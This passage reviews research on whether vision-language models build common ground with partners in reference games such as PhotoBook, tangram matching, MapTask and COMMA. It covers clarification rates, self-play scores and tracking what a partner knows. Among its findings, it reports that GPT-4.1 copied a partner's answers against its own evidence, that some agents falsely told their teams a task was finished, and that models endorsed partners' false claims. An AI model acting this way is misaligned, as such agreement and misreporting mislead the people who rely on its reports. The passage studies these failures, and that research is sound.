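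The models' long descriptions are also a robust finding. GPT-5.5 kept giving detailed descriptions and asking for confirmation even when its prompt encouraged it to reuse names and it was already so accurate that extra detail could help little. Telling a model to be brief removes the extra words, but Zeng, Paige and colleagues warn that using short names early could harm a partner who sees an object differently. The explicit prompt has not been tested in a basket game with people.

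### Mistakes the human partner can't see

People can help a model correct a misunderstanding only if they notice it. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies this in a puzzle with two roles. The helper sees a pattern of four pieces and tells the worker how to rebuild it from a set of 24 similar-looking pieces. The pair rebuilds patterns from the same pieces several times, so the two have a chance to agree on names for the pieces.

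The live games used GPT-4.1. According to a summary of the results by Zeng, Paige and colleagues, the model sometimes failed to clarify when its partner asked, or to change its assumptions after a correction. Partners reused each other's words less as the game went on, and people adopted the model's expressions more often than the model adopted theirs.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, then tested whether newer models check more often when they are unsure. They replayed turns from the recorded games with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as the worker. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of the turns with pictures and GPT-5 on 16.7%, with GPT-5.5 in between. The models usually placed a piece even when they were most uncertain, and their accuracy on those turns was low.

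The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were only partly useful. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, errors rose from 0% to 77%, and so did the models' uncertainty rise. But when they added pieces easy to confuse with the target, errors rose from 19% to 50% while uncertainty hardly changed. The second situation is closer to the basket game, where a description can sound precise and still fit two objects.

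In the basket game, by contrast, GPT-5.2 asked for confirmation far too often when it played the matcher. Its prompt had encouraged it to ask questions and say when it was unsure. The two results suggest that how often a model checks depends more on its instructions than on whether anything is actually ambiguous.

Poelitz and colleagues tested whether people notice the resulting errors by showing 210 participants recorded turns and asking whether the worker had chosen the right piece. Participants who saw only the model's original message, which often just repeated the helper's words, accepted 78% of the wrong placements. They distinguished right from wrong placements no better than chance.

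Other participants saw a precise description of the chosen piece, with an expression of doubt whenever the choice was wrong. They accepted only 36% of the wrong placements but 74% of the right ones, and detected errors about as well as people who could see the worker's board. The director can check the matcher's choice if the matcher describes it in its own words instead of repeating the instruction.

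The improvement depended on the researchers knowing which placements were wrong. When the researchers instead added doubt based on the model's own uncertainty, participants became more cautious but did not make better decisions. Those participants were also judging recordings, so they could not ask the model questions.

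## Experiments in which models are paired with each other

In self-play, models fill all the roles, so researchers can cheaply run hundreds of games with the same pictures and prompts. No person can ask a better question or guess the meaning of a model's unclear message, so the result depends only on the models.

*COMMA* (Ossowski, Maqbool and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, shows how much the partner matters. It adapts a video game in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the manual for defusing it. In the benchmark, a "solver" sees a puzzle, such as a row of coloured wires, and an "expert" has the instructions. Pairs of GPT-4o earned 42% of the available points over ten puzzles, compared with 19% for a solver that acted at random. When a person replaced GPT-4o as the solver, the score rose to 69%.

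The human solvers were the researchers who had designed the puzzles, so 69% is probably close to the upper limit. The tangram game had the opposite result, with mixed pairs ending up far behind pairs of models. A COMMA solver mostly reports things with ordinary names, like colours and letters, which people do very reliably, but tangrams have no such names. Self-play can therefore make a model look like a better or a worse partner for people than it is, depending on the task.

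COMMA also tested models trained to reason at length before answering. Two of them, LLaVA-CoT and R1-OneVision, scored no better than choosing actions at random. Ossowski and colleagues found that reasoning models in the solver role often tried to work out the puzzle alone instead of asking the expert. The paper reports a much higher score of 54% for the reasoning model o4-mini, but the ten puzzle scores it lists for that model average about 44%.

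### High scores with little common ground

Imai and colleagues compared pairs of models with pairs of people on PhotoBook, a game in which two players each see a set of similar photos. The players chat to work out which photos they share, and then each privately marks three photos as "common" or "different". The photos return in later rounds, so the players can reuse descriptions that worked. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each played 50 games of three rounds with a copy of itself.

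The researchers used four measures:

- Grounding efficiency compares a pair's score with the number of words and turns it needed.
- Content alignment is how closely a description matches its photo, according to CLIP, a model that rates the similarity of texts and pictures. A second version subtracts the description's average similarity to the other photos, to show whether it singles out the right one.
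- Lexical adaptation is how much speakers reuse earlier wording. It counts the words a speaker adds or replaces when describing a photo again, and ignores the words they drop. Going from "the brown dog on the sofa" to "the brown dog" adds nothing new.
- Human-likeness compares whole conversations. A program turns each one into a list of numbers, then compares the distance between human and model conversations with the distances within each group.

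| | Score (maximum 18) | Words per game | Turns per game | Distance from human conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 | 63% |

Imai and colleagues conclude that the models get nearly the same results as people but reach them differently. The first claim is generous, because players who tossed a coin for every photo would score 9 out of 18 on average. People got 85% of the way from 9 to a perfect score, GPT-4.1 got 67% and Claude 40%.

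People used about five words per turn, checking one detail at a time, while GPT-4.1 used about 55. GPT-4.1 had the best score of the three models, but its score fell from round to round, and its conversations were much less like human ones than GPT-4o-mini's were. Ranking the models by score would therefore give a different order from ranking them by how human-like their conversations were.

Content alignment did not predict success either. People's descriptions matched the photos less closely as the game went on, yet their scores were the highest. One would expect this if they were forming conceptual pacts, since a name like "scary rodent" leaves out most of what is in the picture. Claude's descriptions matched the photos more closely over time.

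On the measure of lexical adaptation, models and people all introduced fewer new words in later rounds, but people's rate fell fastest. As with word overlap in the basket game, repeating a long description word for word improves the score.

### Copying a partner's answers

The models got some answers right without understanding, by copying their partner. Suppose one player announces that its photos are "common, different, common", and the other gives the same answer without checking its own photos. The copied answer is right whenever the two players need the same three labels, which was the case in 56 of the 150 rounds that each model played.

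GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 points higher (out of 6) in rounds where the labels matched than in other rounds. For people the difference was less than 0.1, so the rounds with matching labels weren't simply easier. Imai and colleagues call the copying sycophancy, which means agreeing with a partner against one's own evidence.

The difference shows that one partner's answers influenced the other's, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the two understood each other. They also describe GPT-4.1's score as inflated, but the difference doesn't show that the total was too high, let alone by how much. Copying raises the score when the labels match and lowers it when they don't, and in most rounds they didn't match.

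A revised prompt that told GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses cut the difference to 0.26 and made the conversations shorter and more like human ones. Some of the earlier behaviour evidently came from the original prompt, which also mentioned six photos although each model received three.

### Does an agreed name belong to the pair?

Two partners who use the same words may have agreed on them, or each may have chosen them independently. Independent matches are especially likely between copies of one model. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* presents a way to tell the difference, using 42 pairs of people from an existing collection of spoken tangram games and 45 pairs of GPT-5 instances.

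The board has 20 coloured tangrams. One partner describes a highlighted piece, the other tries to pick it out, and they swap roles after each success. A wrong guess lowers the score, but the round continues until the guesser finds the piece. GPT-5 completed 95% of its rounds and needed 2.03 turns on average. A round takes at least two turns, one for the description and one for the answer, so the first guess was usually right.

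People needed fewer turns as the session went on. They took 3.93 turns per success over their first 20 rounds, compared with 2.56 over the whole session. Their descriptions of a piece also shortened, from 29 words the first time to 15 the second. GPT-5's went from 72 words to 69.

To test whether the shared wording depended on the partner, the researchers created artificial pairs from the recordings. They matched a round from one pair with a round in which a different pair described the same shape at about the same point in its game. Both speakers in an artificial pair had experience with the shape, but not with each other. If partners had agreed on a name, real pairs should share more wording than artificial ones.

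In real human pairs, about one in five turns contained an expression that both partners used. Such turns were rare in artificial pairs, whose members had never played together. For GPT-5, the figure was 98% in both real and artificial pairs, so a copy that had never played with the speaker used much the same words as the speaker's actual partner.

This is good evidence that copies of a model can share wording without agreeing on it, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 never forms such agreements. GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, so nearly all of them were bound to contain some shared expression, and a score of 98% leaves little room for real pairs to score higher. A second analysis, which tracked how much shared wording the pairs used over time, found a modest difference between real and artificial GPT-5 pairs in the middle rounds.

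The comparison also made it easier for the artificial pairs of models to agree. All the model pairs saw boards from the same human session. The researchers matched the models' rounds by the exact piece but the human rounds only by outline, so the two pieces in a human match could differ in size or colour. Two copies of GPT-5 shown the same lime-green piece will both say "lime-green", whereas two people from different sessions may have seen pieces of different colours.

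Partners did not change during this study, unlike in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment. The artificial pairs show that a new partner would probably have used the same words, but they don't show whether GPT-5 would have detected the change and adapted to it.

The researchers also report that GPT-5's failures came late in the game, and they connect this with its poor use of shared history. A simpler explanation is that the failures came last because they stopped the game. The software ended a session as soon as a describer broke the rules by typing the two-letter label that identified the piece. All 45 sessions ended this way, and exactly 45 rounds failed, so the failures appear to be these rule violations. Because sessions ended early, each piece came up only 1.7 times per session on average, compared with 3.9 times for people, which gave GPT-5 few chances to shorten a description.

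### Why some pairs fail at tangrams

Other pairs of models play very poorly. In *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* (2025), people improved from 78% to 96% accuracy over six rounds, while pairs of five different VLMs scored between 10% and 30% and hardly improved, even though they had the full conversation and regular reports of their accuracy. The researchers were most puzzled that the first descriptions by the directors, the models that described the tangrams, seemed largely accurate.

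An accurate description may not be enough to identify a tangram. For example, "a figure with a triangle on top" may be true of half the tangrams on the board. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* reports a similar problem with models based on Gemma 3, whose descriptions did not distinguish one tangram from another. Training the image encoder further while leaving the language model unchanged addressed this, which suggests that the main obstacle was seeing the differences between the shapes.

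Errors may also come from the matcher. Before choosing GPT-5, *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* tested whether other models could read the labels on the pieces. Llama 3.2 Vision read only 19% correctly. GPT-4o read 90% correctly but often revealed the labels during difficult rounds. A matcher that can't read the labels will give wrong answers even if it understands every description, so the 95% success rate partly reflects the choice of a model that could read them.

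Feedback also differed. The successful GPT-5 pairs in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* saw the right figure after every choice, so they could connect a description with its picture even after a misunderstanding. An accuracy report shows that there was a mistake, but not which description was misunderstood.

These studies differ in so many ways that no single difference can explain the results. But they do rule out a general claim that VLMs either can or can't play reference games with each other.

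### Seeing or collaborating

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) tried to sort the failures by type. They paired copies of GPT-4o on four tasks, with 100 games per task and a limit of 30 turns. In the tangram task, one agent sees a sequence of four figures and the other has to reproduce it. In the map task, one agent sees a map with obstacles and directs the other, who can move but can't see the map. In the scene task, each agent sees a picture with two objects missing, and together they have to find all four differences. In the grid task, both see the same grid, but one can place only crosses and the other only circles.

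The researchers later ran 50 more games per task with extra instructions on how to collaborate. This is how often the pairs succeeded:

| | Original prompt | With extra instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 80% | 88% |
| Grid | 73% | 80% |
| Map | 55% | 68% |
| Tangrams | 34% | 46% |
| All tasks | 60.5% | 70.5% |

GPT-4o also read the 400 original conversations and listed 1,621 errors, including errors in games that ended well. A program then grouped the errors by the similarity of their descriptions:

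| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Coordination: not checking whether the task is really finished | 34.7% |
| Coordination: vague, wordy or repetitive messages | 17.4% |
| Adaptation: not using feedback | 21.2% |
| Adaptation: losing track of what the pair has tried | 15.1% |
| Perception: poor spatial reasoning | 6.0% |
| Perception: misreading the image | 5.6% |

By this count, coordination accounts for 52.1% of the errors, adaptation for 36.3% and perception for only 11.6%. If that is right, the models struggle mostly with collaboration rather than perception.

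The count probably understates the role of perception. Judging by the published prompt, GPT-4o read the conversations without the pictures. If a director misdescribes a tangram, the text contains a plausible description followed by wrong choices, which looks like a failure to use feedback. About 97% of the misread images came from the grid task, where an agent's claims about crosses and circles can contradict a tool's report in the same conversation. Almost none came from the tangram task, although it depends heavily on recognising unfamiliar shapes and had the lowest success rate.

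But poor vision can't explain some of the errors, because a person with very bad eyesight could have avoided them. One pair submitted a sequence of tangrams, learned that two were wrong, tried another sequence, and then submitted the first one again. In a grid game, a tool reported one remaining difference, and both agents decided that the tool was mistaken.

Failing to use feedback was also the error most closely tied to the outcome, occurring in 78.5% of failed games and 21.5% of successful ones. Part of this difference may arise because failed games usually last longer and leave more time for errors. But length can't be the whole explanation, because other errors, including failures to check whether the task was finished, were more common in successful games.

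The extra instructions provide better evidence because they changed the models' behaviour without changing their vision. Hernandez and Wilson told the agents, among other things, never to resubmit a failed answer and to try a different approach after two failures. The overall success rate rose by ten percentage points, which was statistically significant, but the gains on individual tasks were not. At least some of the original failures were therefore due to poor collaboration. More than half of the tangram games still failed, which is consistent with the models still having trouble telling the shapes apart.

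All the agents in this study were GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may have a different mix of problems. For example, the pairs of GPT-5.2 that Zeng and colleagues tested did well in the first round, so poor vision probably didn't cause their later decline.

### What a high score in self-play establishes

A pair of models that scores well can evidently see the pictures, describe them well enough for each other and follow the rules of the game. A high score shows that the pair has also built common ground only if the game can't be won without it. In COMMA, Ossowski and colleagues limited each GPT-4o agent to the latest message. The average score fell only from 42% to 36%, but the score on the maze puzzle fell from 33% to 3%. We could therefore learn something about how partners use their shared history from a high score on the maze, but not from one on most of the other puzzles.

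Low scores are in some ways easier to interpret. Copies of one model probably interpret a picture the same way, so their failures are more likely to come from poor vision, lost information or bad coordination.

A high score also doesn't show that a person could have followed the conversation. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) found that models can settle on wordings that outsiders find hard to interpret. Researchers could easily check for this by having people read the earlier rounds of a self-play game, giving them the descriptions from the last round, and counting how often they pick the right picture.

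## Tests of whether models track what a partner knows

When two copies of a model play together, their shared wording can make it hard to tell whether either tracks what the other knows. Other tests give two partners different information and ask a model to work out what each understands. Some use recorded human conversations, so a model can't succeed just because its partner interprets pictures the same way.

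### Two maps and a parked van

In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) used 128 conversations from the MapTask, an older collection of dialogues in which one person, the giver, describes a route so that another, the follower, can draw it on their own map. Neither can see the other's map, and the maps differ on purpose. A landmark may have a different name on each map ("white water" and "rapids"), appear on only one, or appear twice on one and once on the other.

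On one pair of maps, the giver has two parked vans and the follower has one. The giver says "the parked van" and means the upper one, but the follower takes it to mean the lower one. Someone who could see both maps would know that the phrase could mean the same thing to both people, but whether it does depends on what they have said to each other. If the follower had asked "the one at the bottom left?", the giver could have corrected the mistake, and the van would have become part of their common ground.

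The dataset records what each partner took each of 13,077 referring expressions to mean. In 72.1% of cases, the partners had the same landmark in mind ("aligned"). In 26.0%, they had not settled on one yet ("pending"). In 1.8%, or 239 cases, they thought they agreed but had different landmarks in mind ("misunderstood").

A VLM read part of a conversation with one expression marked, and answered yes or no to whether both partners understood it the same way. Li and colleagues varied how much of the conversation the model received. The shortest version covered only the current stretch of the route, up to the marked phrase. The longest ran from the start of the conversation to the end of that stretch, so it could include a later correction. The researchers also varied what the model knew about the maps. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 8B with the longest version, in percent:

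| Information about the maps | Answered yes | Aligned cases correct | Pending cases correct | Misunderstood cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 59.0 | 69.1 | 47.3 |
| Both maps | 72.7 | 82.2 | 52.3 | 45.6 |
| Giver's map only | 79.1 | 87.9 | 44.1 | 37.2 |
| Follower's map only | 79.4 | 87.2 | 41.9 | 25.5 |
| List of landmark names | 67.5 | 75.6 | 54.4 | 37.2 |
| List and description of the differences | 71.6 | 81.0 | 54.0 | 36.8 |
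| Two blank images | 18.4 | 22.0 | 91.3 | 86.6 |
| Landmarks from unrelated maps | 19.3 | 22.2 | 88.6 | 85.8 |

### Why the maps helped and misled

With both maps, the model's overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 73.7%, slightly above the 72.1% it would score by always answering yes. If aligned and non-aligned cases count equally, so that always answering yes scores 50%, its accuracy rose only from 63% to 67%. The maps made the model slightly better at telling the cases apart and much more likely to say yes.

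The model answered yes in 72.7% of cases overall, which is almost exactly the true share of aligned cases. But it wrongly counted the partners as agreeing in nearly half of the pending cases, where they still had work to do. An assistant that made this mistake would carry on when it should ask a question.

Written information about the landmarks had nearly the same effect as the map images, while blank images made the model answer no most of the time. The shift towards yes therefore came from information about the maps, not the mere presence of images.

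Li and colleagues conclude that the model treats a landmark's presence on both maps as evidence that the partners have agreed on it. However, the model answered yes even more often when it had only one map and couldn't check whether the landmark was on the other. It may have treated its own success in finding a suitable landmark as sufficient evidence that both partners had found it too.

The conversation should be the best evidence of what the partners have established. Without maps, going from the shortest to the longest version of the conversation raised the researchers' summary score, which weights yes and no equally, by 0.15. With both maps, the gain was only 0.08. The smaller gain could mean that the model relied on the maps instead of following the conversation, but the score with maps also started higher and had less room to rise.

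The maps also made the model more confident, including when it was wrong. In non-aligned cases, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 percentage points without maps to 40 with both maps. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because any model that leans towards the more common answer will look overconfident when the less common answer is correct.

### Which models assume agreement

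The effect varied across the five VLMs. With both maps, yes answers rose from 51.5% to 72.7% for Qwen3-VL 8B and from 48.3% to 70.7% for Qwen3-VL 2B, so these two models answered as if there was agreement in most cases. Yes answers also rose for Gemma 3 4B (from 27.9% to 40.0%) and Gemma 3 12B (from 10.7% to 23.1%), but both models still answered yes far less often than they should have. For Qwen3-VL 4B, yes answers fell from 36.8% to 22.5%.

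Poor map reading may explain part of the difference. The Gemma models made more mistakes when listing the landmarks, such as reading "picket fence" as "picker fence", and a model can't be misled by a map it can't read. But map reading doesn't explain why Qwen3-VL 4B was the only Qwen model to become more cautious, since it listed the landmarks slightly more accurately than the other two. Size doesn't explain the pattern either, since the smallest Qwen model behaved like the largest.

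All five models tested were small open models that had to answer in one word without reasoning first. The study is therefore good evidence that a VLM can confuse what partners could share with what they have established, but weak evidence of how often the largest assistants do so.

Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, also used MapTask conversations. The three language models they tested were much better at detecting misalignment with only the giver's map than with both partners' maps. With both maps, all three models misclassified the same 35 cases in which the partners' views clashed. With only the giver's map, all three misclassified just one such case. Zhu and colleagues explain that a single viewpoint directs the model to the relevant difference, while two complete maps make it harder to find.

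By contrast, Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy on misunderstandings rose from 37.2% to 45.6% when it was given the follower's map as well as the giver's. The studies used different models and prompts, so it isn't clear when a second viewpoint helps. In both studies, models that could see everything still missed many cases in which the partners differed, so more information about each side would not be enough to solve the problem.

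### Listening in on human pairs

The MapTask test covers one phrase at a time. Wang and colleagues tested whether VLMs can follow a whole matching game, and whether they learn a pair's private names for the pictures as they go. They gave seven models the transcripts of ten human pairs matching pictures of baskets and dogs. For each round, a model saw 13 numbered pictures in a new order and had to list the ten targets in the order the director described them. Random guessing would get about 8% right.

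GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged between 45.8% and 76.5%, depending on the round, the pictures and the round in which they started listening. The three open models ranged from 4.4% to 42.8%. This is the average change in accuracy per round for models that listened from the beginning, in percentage points, with an asterisk where the trend is statistically significant:

| | Baskets | Dogs |
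|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +2.6* | +3.5* |
| GPT-4o | +1.9* | +3.4* |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +1.6 | +2.4* |
| GPT-4o-mini | +2.7* | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | +1.2 | +2.1 |
| Pixtral 12B | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | −2.3* | −0.1 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that none of the models improved consistently across both sets of pictures and all starting rounds. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o gained nearly as much per round as the human overhearers in Schober and Clark's experiment, who gained only about three points. The models differed more clearly from people in accuracy. The highest average any model reached in any round was below the roughly 80% that people achieved in their first. This comparison is rough because those people listened to different conversations, and no one has had people overhear the basket and dog recordings under the same conditions as the models.

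The models also benefited less reliably than people from hearing the early rounds, in which the partners explain in full the names they use. The later GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet started, the worse they tended to do on baskets, but most of the other models showed no such pattern.

In follow-up tests, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL 32B received one basket or dog description at a time instead of the whole transcript. First-round accuracy rose by 13 to 17 points in three of the four comparisons, while GPT-4o's gain of 4.4 points on baskets was not statistically significant. Some of the original errors therefore came from dividing a long conversation into ten descriptions and keeping them in order, not from failing to recognise the objects.

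GPT-4o's accuracy in rounds 2 to 4 fell by 14 to 26 points when it received all four rounds at once, even though it could then look up what a short name had meant earlier. Telling the models the right answers after each round made no significant difference. To use those answers, a model had to match each number to a picture in the old arrangement and then find the same picture in the new one, so this failure could reflect poor handling of several images as well as poor use of common ground.

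The order of the pictures alone could change the results considerably. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each first-round basket conversation 30 times with the pictures in different orders. The middle half of the scores for a single conversation spanned 21.5 points on average. With that much variation, an improvement of two or three points per round is hard to detect. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and this test has no published results for newer ones.

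### Choosing the same word without talking

In a test without pictures, errors can't come from poor vision. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) asked two copies of a language model to choose the same word from a list without communicating. The copies had to find a Schelling point, a choice that stands out because each player expects the other to expect it.

In one game, one player is a tailor and the other a surgeon. The words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The expected answer changes with what the players know:

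- If both know each other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which suits both.
- If only the tailor knows who the partner is, both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of sewing, and the tailor should take this into account.
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either.

The researchers tested 14 models on ten such scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the expected word in nearly every game of the first two kinds. Most other models did so in only about 20 to 30% of games in which one player knew more. Usually the player who knew both professions chose a word that the partner had no reason to choose. In their written reasoning, the models often treated something only they knew as shared knowledge.

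When neither player knew the other's profession, most models almost never chose "bicycle" unless the prompt told them to think about the other player's knowledge. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble without that instruction. But it is debatable whether "bicycle" is the right answer, because a tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that the partner is a surgeon and choose "stitches". Without results from people, it isn't clear how many would choose "bicycle".

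The condition in which one player knows more is stronger evidence, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's success shows that the game is playable. It also suggests that at least some language models can keep track of what a partner knows. In many failed games, however, the model correctly described both players' knowledge in its written reasoning but still chose the wrong word. NormAct found a similar gap between knowing social norms and acting on them.

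### Missing a partner's mistakes

A collaborator who follows what a partner is doing should notice when something goes wrong. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) examined whether Gemini did this as it watched children's screens and talked with them while they solved tasks in Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks. In 1,170 coded cases from classrooms, Gemini correctly identified a mistake 151 times, hinted at one 33 times and missed one 371 times. In one example, it told a child that the blocks were nested correctly when they were not.

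Gemini missed a mistake in 31.7% of all cases. Some cases contained no mistake, so it must have missed a higher share of the actual mistakes. In 48 cases, it reported a mistake that did not exist. Gemini could see the child's screen, so many of these failures may come from misreading the blocks and have little to do with what the child knew.

When partners see different things, neither can check the other's reports by looking. *Communicating about Space* (2026) describes a game in which two copies of Gemini 3 Pro were given views of the same scene from different positions and had to compare distances between objects. They settled on the wrong black desk early in the conversation, and neither copy detected the mistake. Some of their later reasoning was sound, but it was about the wrong desk.

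Such errors can do damage even when they are rare. In 1 to 1.5% of cases in MECoBench's household tasks, an agent falsely told its team that the work was finished. Liu and colleagues report that success in those cases was 73.7% lower in tasks that agents could do in parallel and 40.9% lower in tasks with a fixed sequence, because the teams stopped early.

### Accepting right and wrong proposals

In *MT-PINGEVAL*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of models on five games in which each player has private information. Each player could write up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) in total over a conversation of 2 to 16 turns. In most of the games, accuracy stayed flat or fell as the number of turns grew. Extra turns should never have lowered accuracy, since the players could split the same message into smaller parts, and should have raised it when a question would be useful.

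The models often stopped before using all their turns. In a game of picking out a photo, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average. People playing a similar game with more photos succeeded 86 to 91% of the time, with turns of about ten words. They had no limit on turns or words, so the success rates aren't directly comparable, but people evidently made good use of short questions and answers.

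The researchers tested for sycophancy using a chess game in which two players each get a board position as text and must decide together whose comes earlier in the match. With reasoning switched on and a limit of eight turns, a player suggested an answer without committing to it in 42.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's conversations and 21.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For Flash, 90% of the suggestions that partners accepted were right, compared with 83.4% of final answers overall. For Pro, the figures were 95% and 91.4%. Partners were far more likely to accept a right suggestion than a wrong one.

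This counts against the idea that the models accept any suggestion. But it doesn't show that they were good at rejecting mistakes, because copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted wrong suggestions about as often as chance would predict, and copies of Flash accepted them more often than that. Most of the accepted suggestions were right partly because most of the suggestions made were right.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, also found some form of sycophancy in 16 to 20% of the chess conversations, depending on the model. Usually a player had endorsed a false or unsupported claim. These rates were not clearly related to success in the game, so much of this agreement may have been stylistic.

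### Eager to agree or unable to keep track

In one chess conversation, Alice has a white bishop on G4 and Bob reports a black bishop on the same square. Their boards show different moments of the match, so both positions are possible, but Alice says Bob's is impossible. Bob apologises for misspeaking, then repeats the same position. His apology looks like sycophancy, but the exchange began with Alice failing to keep Bob's board separate from her own.

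Sycophancy and weak tracking make different predictions about what information a model has, but both can lead it to agree with a false claim. A sycophantic model has the right evidence but gives way to its partner, while a model with weak tracking never works out that the claim conflicts with the evidence, or loses that information later. Either could explain the "Got it" that GPT-5.2 gave a human matcher who objected to a wrong basket.

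Sycophancy is unlikely to explain several of the results above. A model that reads a MapTask transcript has no partner to please. Qwen3-VL 8B mostly said no when the maps were blank, so it did not simply prefer to say yes. The players in the word game never spoke to each other. A wish to agree also can't explain why Gemini told some children that they had made mistakes when they had not. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of teams of language models, describes failures in which no agent asked the necessary question, and others in which an agent confirmed its own proposal before its partner had checked it.

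The best evidence for sycophancy comes from the PhotoBook game, where GPT-4.1 apparently copied its partner's labels although it had access to its own photos. Preference training could encourage such agreement, but a model may also copy because its interpretation of the photos is uncertain, in which case relying on the partner would be reasonable.

Measures of sycophancy can also be badly wrong. *To See or To Please* (2026) compared how VLMs respond to real and blank images, and at first classified 75.9% of cases as "visual sycophancy". The method treated every response to a blank image as made up, although many models had explicitly described the image as black. After a correction, the figure fell to 28.1%, and the paper withdrew its claim that this kind of sycophancy dominates.

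On balance, weak tracking explains more of these failures than sycophancy does, although sycophancy probably contributes to some of them. A clearer test would be to ask a model privately whether a partner's claim fits the image it was given, and then see how it answers the partner. A model that rejects the claim in private but accepts it in conversation is being sycophantic, whereas if it accepts the claim both times, the problem is in its perception or tracking.

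Two newer benchmarks contain suitable false claims. In *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026), a colleague's reply concerns the wrong place, period or definition, and the main agent has to notice the mistake and ask again. In *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a user asks questions about an object, describing it correctly for three turns and then wrongly for seven. The model can correct the description or just answer the question. Just answering isn't necessarily sycophantic, because people also let a partner's wrong word pass when they know what the partner means.

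## Training experiments and the causes they point to

Researchers have proposed five explanations for why VLMs talk too much, ask too few questions and overlook norms: training data that rarely show physical norms, captions written for no particular reader, preference training that judges single answers, no penalty for extra words, and a difference in how models and people see the same picture. Most of these explanations began as remarks in papers that tested something else. Newer experiments change how a model is trained and measure whether people understand it better, and their results make some explanations more plausible than others.

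### Few examples of physical norms

People learn many norms by trial and error, such as when a child pushes into a queue and the others object. VLMs learn instead from huge collections of web pages. Rezaei and colleagues argue that these pages contain few examples of people reasoning about norms in a physical setting. For instance, someone captioning a photo of two people carrying a sofa is unlikely to mention that one of them slowed down at the door so the other could turn.

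Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence of this scarcity and did not count examples in any model's training data. They also observed that the best open models did about as well on EgoNormia as the best closed ones, and concluded that no developer currently prioritizes training for norms. This inference is weak, because the models would also score about the same if every developer trained for norms. The scores also differed by about 12 percentage points in the version of the paper that makes this argument, where the best open model working from video scored 41.5% and the best closed one 53.7%.

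A rival explanation is that models have the relevant knowledge but don't reason well enough to apply it. Rezaei and colleagues assume that reasoning about norms improves with general reasoning ability, since reasoning models such as o3-mini improved most when given a written description of the scene. NormAct's results also fit this explanation, because a general reminder was enough to make models follow many norms they had been breaking. Retrieving similar cases helped GPT-4o, but this could mean either that it lacked the knowledge or that it needed a prompt to use it.

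Training on first-person examples made five models worse at choosing their own action in EgoGapBench, so more footage alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. A direct test would add examples of some norms to a model's training data and check whether it then follows those norms more often than other norms.

### Captions that address nobody in particular

A caption has to fit its picture, but it doesn't have to distinguish the picture from similar ones, and its writer gets no reply. Captions also use words in their usual meanings. A model can learn from captions that the word "basket" goes with baskets, but not that two people have agreed to call one basket a scary rodent.

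Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, tested how well models single out an object. They collected 1,485 photos, each with one marked object, and had people describe the object in writing and in speech. VLMs described the same objects under a default prompt, which asked for a description that fits only that object, and under a "brief" prompt, which also asked them to be as concise as possible. Human listeners then saw the photo without the mark. They could click on an object, report that several seemed to fit, or report that they couldn't find one. When a description did single out the object, annotators marked the words that had not helped. These are some of the results, in percent:

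| | Object found | Several objects seemed to fit | Unhelpful words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, spoken | 92.2 | 0.7 | 9.2 |
| People, written | 89.3 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o, default | 59.8 | 24.0 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4o, brief | 51.7 | 31.5 | 52.8 |
| XComposer, default | 52.2 | 24.9 | 92.8 |
| XComposer, brief | 51.7 | 31.5 | 80.4 |
| MiniCPM-V, default | 45.1 | 34.6 | 93.0 |
| MiniCPM-V, brief | 45.8 | 39.0 | 72.9 |
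| CogVLM-Grounding, default | 26.7 | 47.3 | 26.4 |

The models' descriptions were both too long and too vague. Asking GPT-4o to be brief removed many useless words but also some that listeners needed.

Listeners using GPT-4o's default descriptions found the right object 83.3% of the time when it was the only one of its kind in the photo, but only 48.1% of the time when there were several. People's spoken descriptions worked almost equally well in both cases (93.5% and 91.7%). One would expect this drop from a model that has learned to write captions, because a caption usually only needs to name the kind of object.

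CogVLM-Grounding had extra training in linking phrases to parts of an image. It used few unnecessary words, but listeners found the object only about a quarter of the time. Skill at linking words to images evidently doesn't make a model good at grounding with a partner.

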